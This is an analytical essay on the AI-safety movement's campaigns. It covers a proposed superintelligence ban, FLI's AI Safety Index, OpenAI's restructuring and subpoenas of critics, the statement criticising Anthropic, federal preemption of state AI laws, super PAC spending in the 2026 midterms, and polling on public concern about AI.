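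Brakel answers that governments should invest in verification technology built into hardware, so that a future agreement could cover both China and the United States. The plan is sensible, but it implies that a ban cannot yet rely on such technology. The Red Lines organisers point to arms control instead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a worse precedent because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. AI development is easier to detect than a germ laboratory as long as it depends on enormous data centres, but it may not always.

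The fear of falling behind China has more political force. Støre summarised President Trump's position as "the only thing that matters is beating China". If the United States stopped and China did not, China could gain military and economic advantages that no later agreement would reverse. Campaigners reply that a ban should bind both countries, and that Chinese experts want limits too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several leading Chinese professors signed the Red Lines call. Their signatures make talks more plausible but do not commit the Chinese government, which has joined neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call.

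Campaigners also argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. This argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence to escape control. A government that believes its own engineers could manage the system still has a reason to race, and a stronger one if it distrusts its rival's engineers. FLI's statement does not settle whether the United States should stop before China agrees to stop too. The ban would be much easier to defend if it took effect in both countries at once.

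The third objection is that a ban could concentrate power. Someone would have to enforce it, decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and perhaps license the research needed to reach one. Whoever held that authority could end up with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which is close to the outcome Vitalik Buterin feared when he distanced himself from FLI. The declaration's signers respond that a few companies are already acquiring such power, and they want rules against monopolies and corporate influence over regulators. Those rules would restrain companies more than governments, so they only partly address Buterin's concern.

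This danger is more serious the further enforcement would have to reach. A limit on only the largest data centres would affect a small number of companies. If training a dangerous model became cheap, the same ban would require governments to watch universities, small businesses and eventually private citizens. Supporters therefore have reason to want a ban early, while it can still be narrow, but that is also when the evidence for it is least likely to convince the governments that would have to agree.

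## Campaigns aimed at AI companies

No government has agreed to prohibit superintelligence, so campaigners also pressure the companies that might build it. They grade developers on safety, and in November 2026 they denounced Anthropic the day before its shares began trading. A campaign over OpenAI's legal structure had the clearest result, because two state officials already had power over the charity that controlled the company.

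### FLI's report cards

The Future of Life Institute published its first *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. In it, Tegmark explained that he wanted to give the public "a clear picture" of where AI companies stood on safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta received an F. According to United Nations University, an independent panel of experts assigned the grades using public information and evidence from the companies themselves.

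Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Summer 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each grade has a numerical value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

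The table's overall results come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and its domain grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Summer 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| Overall, Summer 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
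| Information sharing, 2026 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Governance, 2026 | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks, 2026 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety, 2026 | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies failed on existential safety, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that all eight companies reviewed in the previous edition received Ds and Fs for existential safety.

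The leaders' overall scores have risen a little, but this is weak evidence that the index has changed their conduct. The disclosures that SB 53 has required since January 2026 would improve their grades even if the index had no influence. On one of the most important subjects, the companies have regressed despite bad grades. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

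eWeek cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, because they combine technical assessment with matters such as governance and transparency. One indicator records support for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own campaign. *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (FLI, 2025) lists six signers among Anthropic's staff, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none among those companies' leaders. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai. A company could have good safety practices and still oppose a prohibition on superintelligence, so this indicator partly measures agreement with FLI.

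### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profits above a cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control and give the nonprofit shares in return.

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States and can sue one that gives up its assets improperly or abandons its purpose. Kathleen Jennings had this authority in Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and Rob Bonta had it in California, where OpenAI had its headquarters. Campaigners therefore had to persuade these two officials to use their existing powers, but did not need a new law.

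In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Its signers included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart. They argued that the nonprofit's legal duty to put humanity before investors was a safeguard that no payment could replace. A separate coalition of Californian charities and community groups, with the San Francisco Foundation among its leaders, was more concerned about the money and wanted Bonta to make OpenAI transfer the full value of its charitable assets to independent nonprofits.

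On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October, after Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. The main terms were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.
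- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The foundation also received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rose enough. In exchange, it lost its claim to all profits above the old cap, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as profitable as its founders once imagined.

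OpenAI said in May that it had changed its plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. This account may overstate the campaigners' influence, since companies want to seem responsive and the attorneys general had much more power over OpenAI than the campaigners did. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. Even so, the result matches Not For Private Gain's main demand, and public officials can enforce it. Few campaigns against AI companies have achieved as much.

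When the restructuring took effect, however, the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, apart from the chair of the safety committee, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The Californian coalition also did not get the independent charities it wanted.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the attorneys general were still reviewing the plan, OpenAI used its litigation with Musk to subpoena documents from its critics, including at least seven nonprofits.

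*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of 19 August, Tyler Johnston's roommate messaged him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history.

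The groups accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate them. According to The Decoder, they said the company wanted private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time, and details of their contacts and funders. The subpoena Johnston received covered all communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. OpenAI wanted to know whether its competitors had backed the groups. According to The Decoder, Kwon told critics that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas. He also told them that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on how to align it with other standards.

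OpenAI had some grounds for asking Encode about Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring, and Musk had once been a major donor to its funder, FLI. But a question about funding would have been enough, and Johnston offered to answer one for free, with the words "man I wish". It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a small nonprofit's correspondence with legislators about a state bill for its lawsuit with Musk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #15* that earlier reports had made the demands sound limited to supposed links with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, and wrote that these links had clearly never existed.

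The subpoenas could do harm whatever OpenAI intended. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the dispute, and suggested that making a group uninsurable was another way to restrict its speech. However, the subpoenas did not stop the campaigns. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and when Calvin published his account in October, it spread widely and drew much more attention to OpenAI's conduct.

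### The statement on Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence criticism of Anthropic, appeared online on 18 November 2026, four months after the company ranked first in FLI's index. It argues that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

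The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) confirm in its newsletter, *AISN #86*. They counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS says only that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement.

The signers disagree widely on other issues. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Oliver Hart, and the leaders of FLI, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, also signed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who gave the earlier open letters much of their authority, are not among the names displayed on the website.

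Such a wide coalition was possible partly because the text is ambiguous. Someone who opposes most AI regulation can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic wants too much of it. CAIS meant nearly the reverse. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS accused Anthropic, among other things, of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatures therefore show broad distrust of Anthropic but no agreement on what lawmakers should do about it.

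The campaigns' factual charges are mostly sound. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also cites the company's filing for its share offering. In that filing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

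Tegmark went further and called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. This can be consistent with FLI's index, despite the apparent conflict, because a company can publish better safety plans than its rivals and also do more to speed up the race. The index has ten indicators for information sharing and only four for existential safety, so it rewards publishing plans more than it penalises speeding up the race.

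The timing brought publicity but left little opportunity to influence investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest share offering ever, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Institutional investors normally place their orders before the first day of trading, and they had also read a prospectus in which Anthropic itself warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell closer to $1 trillion, though there is no evidence that the statement caused the fall.

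On the day of the offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. In response to critics, a company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted "a race to the top on safety", by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. This response does not explain why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.

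Safety frameworks were common before SB 53 required them, which is some evidence for a race to the top. But FLI's reviewers criticised four companies, including Anthropic, for weakening their pause pledges, so the leader has done no better than its competitors on that subject.

### Donors, staff and rivals

The dispute is bitter partly because the two sides used to be close. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

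Anthropic also shared financial backers with the advocacy groups. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose grant-maker has funded both CAIS and FLI. FLI refuses money from Anthropic, but some other groups that favour regulation do not, and Anthropic has funded pro-regulation election campaigning.

Opponents of regulation sometimes treat these connections as proof that safety groups work for Anthropic. The November statement is good evidence against this, since Tegmark and Aguirre signed it despite sharing a board with Tallinn, an early investor in the company. Tallinn's name is not among those on the website.

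Some of the signers have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS became a safety adviser to Musk's xAI when it launched in 2023, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Readers of a statement about another company's hidden motives would have benefited from knowing about Hendrycks's role, though these interests do not make the charges false.

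Employees are a less visible link between the two sides. In July 2026, 1,134 people at AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By late 2025, only 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed FLI's demand for a prohibition. Many people inside the companies evidently want AI development to slow down, but far fewer will publicly support a ban on what their employers are trying to build. The milder letter was also safer to sign because Amodei and other executives had signed it.

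### Whether to work inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, though they also attribute it partly to the companies' chief executives calling for a slowdown.

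A month later, in an open letter to researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked others to follow. He admitted that he had ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he enjoyed. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. Executives justify the race by pointing to China or claiming that only their own company would use the technology morally. Bengio rejected both arguments and said that no company or country was ready to build such systems safely.

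The letter concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. Employees can also object to a release beforehand, and if they leave, less cautious people may replace them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. FLI quotes that estimate to criticise the company, but someone who thinks the models will be built anyway could just as easily see it as a reason to keep working there.

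Bengio offered researchers another place to work. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This partly answers the objection that researchers who leave AI companies must give up technical work on safety. But Bengio was also recruiting for his own organisation, and Anthropic raised about 400 times as much in its share offering as the two governments had committed to LawZero.

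Much of the disagreement depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic looks good if the problem mainly requires competence and people who care, but that prospects are grim for everyone if it is much harder. In the first case, a careful researcher at Anthropic may determine whether a model is safe or dangerous, but in the second, the researcher mostly helps the company build something nobody can control and makes it look more responsible than it is.

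Employees' influence also depends on how much their employers need them, as it did in the Project Maven protest at Google. Hundreds of Anthropic's employees wanted a slower AI race in July 2026, but there is no sign that they threatened to leave together, and individual resignations do little harm to a company of more than 5,000 people. If Claude continues to take over their work, even a collective threat will be much less effective, so employees who hope to make one have reason to do so soon.

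## Federal override of state laws and the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors have also fought state AI laws in Congress, which could override all of them with a single act. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025. Investors then paid for super PACs to elect a Congress friendlier to the industry, and supporters of regulation set up their own. Most of the industry's candidates in close races lost in November 2026, but so did Republicans in general.

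### What preemption means

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject, which lawyers call federal preemption. It may set a national minimum that states can exceed, or a single standard that they must not exceed. It may also block state rules without replacing them.

Companies argue that a model is available in every state at once, so its developer could face fifty sets of rules, and the strictest large state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but a much weaker one for cancelling state laws while no such standard exists. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

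### The ten-year moratorium

The budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. The ban's backers put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas most legislation needs 60 votes. But the provisions of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore changed the ban so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband money.

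The ban was so broad that it drew opposition from people who rarely worked together. It threatened state rules on faked sexual images, chatbots for children and copies of musicians' voices, as well as any future law on frontier models. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators. Encode and other AI safety groups also opposed it, along with child-protection campaigners, unions and Steve Bannon.

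Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and performers. A day later she abandoned the compromise and proposed deleting the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion once he had lost.

Encode helped to organise the opposition, but Blackburn's stated reason for opposing the provision was that it would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Catastrophic risk was at most a minor part of the argument that changed the result.

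### Later attempts

The Brennan Center (2025) reported that backers of the moratorium were already planning a new version. Republican leaders tried to attach one to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December 2025. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how much the states wanted the money. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month anyway, and California's SB 53 took effect in January.

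In 2026 the dispute was increasingly about what states would get in return for giving up their laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines federal rules for frontier models with preemption. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

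The leak was awkward because Anthropic had supported SB 53 and was paying for a campaign to protect state laws. The campaign opposes freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic could answer that its bill contained such safeguards, but its critics complained that they were inadequate.

### The super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would have $100 million and oppose politicians whose policies "stifle innovation" or help China to lead in AI. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish critics. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, Fairshake put $200 million into that year's elections. Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law the next year, which made the method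 look effective.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, compiled from federal filings, shows that the network raised $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network passed the money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. This may help explain why the network itself announced higher totals, such as the $140 million in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

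Public First, the main network on the other side, also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values. Much of their money comes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists among the donors Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several of the company's researchers.

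In June two Democratic operatives formed a third group, Guardrails Alliance, to directly oppose Leading the Future. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists AI workers, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association among its donors. The group's members worry more about who controls AI than about whether anyone can control it.

Estimates of total spending differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker three days after the election, counted $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is $37.6 million, which is higher than Gage's total for the industry, probably because it includes later filings. By either count, the groups that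 favour regulation spent more on federal candidates than the industry did.

The industry group Leading the Future still had over $20 million after the election. Meta also had its own committees, mainly for state politics. According to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, two of them held a combined $65 million but were dormant.

Leading the Future and Public First did not always oppose each other. In Florida's race for governor, Leading the Future funded a committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds. Public First also advertised for Donalds and praised his apparent opposition to preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Both groups evidently expected Donalds to win, and each may have hoped he would be grateful for its support.

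### New York's 12th District

In October 2025, Alex Bores, who had led the RAISE Act through the New York Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The district covers central Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It is so reliably Democratic that the winner of the primary was almost certain to win the seat.

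Leading the Future made Bores its first target, and nearly all the money it spent against candidates in the election went on opposing him. An early advertisement argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Other advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. The charge was odd because Palantir's co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was one of the network's donors, but it was better suited to Manhattan Democrats than a defence of the AI industry.

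In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were illegally hiding who received the money they spent on campaigning. A watchdog thought that DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, was close enough to his campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The total of $23.2 million was roughly a third of what the two networks spent on all federal candidates. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

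The industry's chosen opponent, Bores, had lost, but the industry had not gained an ally, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The result does not show that the attacks beat Bores, since Lasher, another state legislator and a former aide to the retiring congressman, would have been a strong candidate without any AI money. Still, the safety side had outspent the industry by nearly two to one and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

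The attacks may have hurt the industry more than they helped it. Public First Action's organisers attributed their fundraising to a backlash against the attacks. Sledge (2026) argues in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that this one primary pushed the industry to keep a lower profile. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending in records up to late October had gone to contested general-election races.

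### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained more than 40 seats in the House. The table shows some of the races in which the AI networks spent money. It draws on the two trackers, Stan, Gage, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: about $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
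| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First spent $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Texas 35th | Public First: $1.49 million for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $599,445 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Ohio 7th | Public First: $570,204 for Brian Poindexter (D) | Won |
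| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $262,625 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Neither network did well with Republicans in close races. More than half of Defending Our Values' spending went on four Republicans who lost in November. The Democrats whom Public First backed in the general election won. Guardrails Alliance's five targets all lost, but four of them were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in Congress representing San Francisco.

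The networks' success rates are not very informative, because super PACs can raise them by backing candidates who are certain to win. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake raised its success rate this way. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

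White also calculated, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That figure is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, since $170 million of the $250 million came from the crypto industry. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

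### Was the movement winning?

On 5 November the Future of Life Institute published *The pro-human movement is winning*, a statement by its head of US policy (Kleinman, 2026). It claimed that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI and rebuked those who "took money from Silicon Valley".

Many winners had benefited from Silicon Valley's money. Leading the Future supported plenty of successful candidates in safe seats, and Public First's donors include Anthropic and its staff. The defeat of most Republicans whom Public First had chosen as supporters of AI safeguards is also evidence against the claim. If voters in conservative districts had been choosing candidates mainly by their position on AI, these Republicans would have been the most likely to win.

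Hashim (2026), who writes for a publication about AI politics, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a larger role, attributing the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) also gives it a larger role, reporting in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. These accounts are compatible if AI strengthened voters' existing dislike of the governing party. To measure AI's separate effect, researchers would need to compare swings in places where AI was a prominent issue with swings in otherwise similar places where it was not.

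Votes on data centres are much easier to interpret, because the question was on the ballot. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won.

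### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

Existential risk was a small part of these campaigns. People who vote against a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bill, their water supply or the noise. In the statement, Kleinman blamed the companies for selling "companions for children", replacing workers and forcing data centres on communities, but did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although FLI had spent the previous year calling for a ban on superintelligence.

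Fears of extinction overlap with more immediate complaints about AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He mentioned extinction last, after data centres and job losses.

Local opposition to data centres could still slow AI development more than any open letter has. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. However, companies might build elsewhere, and blocking a data centre does not make the models trained in other data centres safer.

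Fear of catastrophe may influence the text of a law more than it influenced the vote. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. Those are the safety groups' priorities. But members who won by attacking data centres may care more about electricity prices and may not support a bill on frontier models.

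### Charities and party politics

The nonprofit Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies but does not publish its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs when Anthropic was its only known donor. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors voters could not identify. By 30 September, Public First Action had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million raised by the network's two party arms.

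Anthropic's condition is also less of a barrier than it sounds, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's research and issue advertising frees other donors' money for elections. Citation Needed notes the suspicion that the network promotes policies that would benefit Anthropic's business. The leaked bill gave critics a reason to ask whether the network would defend its own idea of safety or its largest known donor's if that donor wanted to override a state law.

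Charities that stay out of elections can still be harmed by the campaigning of other AI safety groups. FLI and the Center for AI Safety cannot legally support candidates, but few voters or legislators distinguish between a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC that all call for AI safety. A scientist who briefs a senator as an impartial expert will be less convincing if the senator has just faced attack advertisements from a group with a similar name. FLI published its statement after the vote and named no candidate, so it stayed within the tax rules. But celebrating a Democratic landslide as a victory for its own movement may make Republicans less willing to listen to it.

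Donors reply that if they stayed out of elections, only the industry would be spending on them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that the group's use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs but not those to its nonprofit, Build American AI. Electoral work also has a respectable precedent in Leo Szilard's Council for a Livable World, which has helped to elect senators since 1962, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept to publishing.

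The reply has some force. A legislator who expects $8 million of attack advertisements for sponsoring a safety bill may decide not to, and the promise of help from the other side reduces that fear. Hashim thinks the industry's defeats will also reduce it in the new Congress. But this argument for a counterweight applies equally to one that names its donors.

Public First tried to avoid partisanship by supporting both parties, and in July its nonprofit announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. A reader commenting on Transformer's article accused the group of backing Trump-aligned candidates with no real commitment to AI safety, and of alienating the left by intervening in contested primaries. Guardrails Alliance is less concerned with balance between the parties. It wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and Gage says groups like it aim more broadly to make Democrats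 the party that stands up to the industry.

That could work in elections but fail in Congress. The moratorium failed in 2025 because Republican governors, attorneys general and senators turned against it, and a strong law will again need support from some of them. Even if Democrats hold the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

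## What surveys and experiments say about the effect on the public

Most Americans in both parties want stricter rules on AI, and FLI takes such opinions as a sign that its movement is winning. To claim credit, campaigners would have to show that people agree with them, that people care enough to act, and that the campaigns caused the agreement or the concern. There is plenty of evidence that people agree, less that they feel strongly, and very little about whether the campaigns influenced them.

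### Trends since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The 2021 question also included a short description of AI. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. The figures by age group come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

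| Survey | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in those months, but GPT-4 was also released then, and ChatGPT was new. Overall concern has been level for three years, even though FLI's annual spending nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Only adults under 30 have become much more worried.

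The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Support for regulation is harder to track because pollsters ask different questions. Rethink Priorities (2023), an American think tank, cites a poll from November 2022 in which 82% supported government regulation of AI, so the letters of 2023 did not create that majority. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 55% favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found 70% support. The pause letter came out between the two polls, but the pollsters also used different samples, which could also explain the difference.

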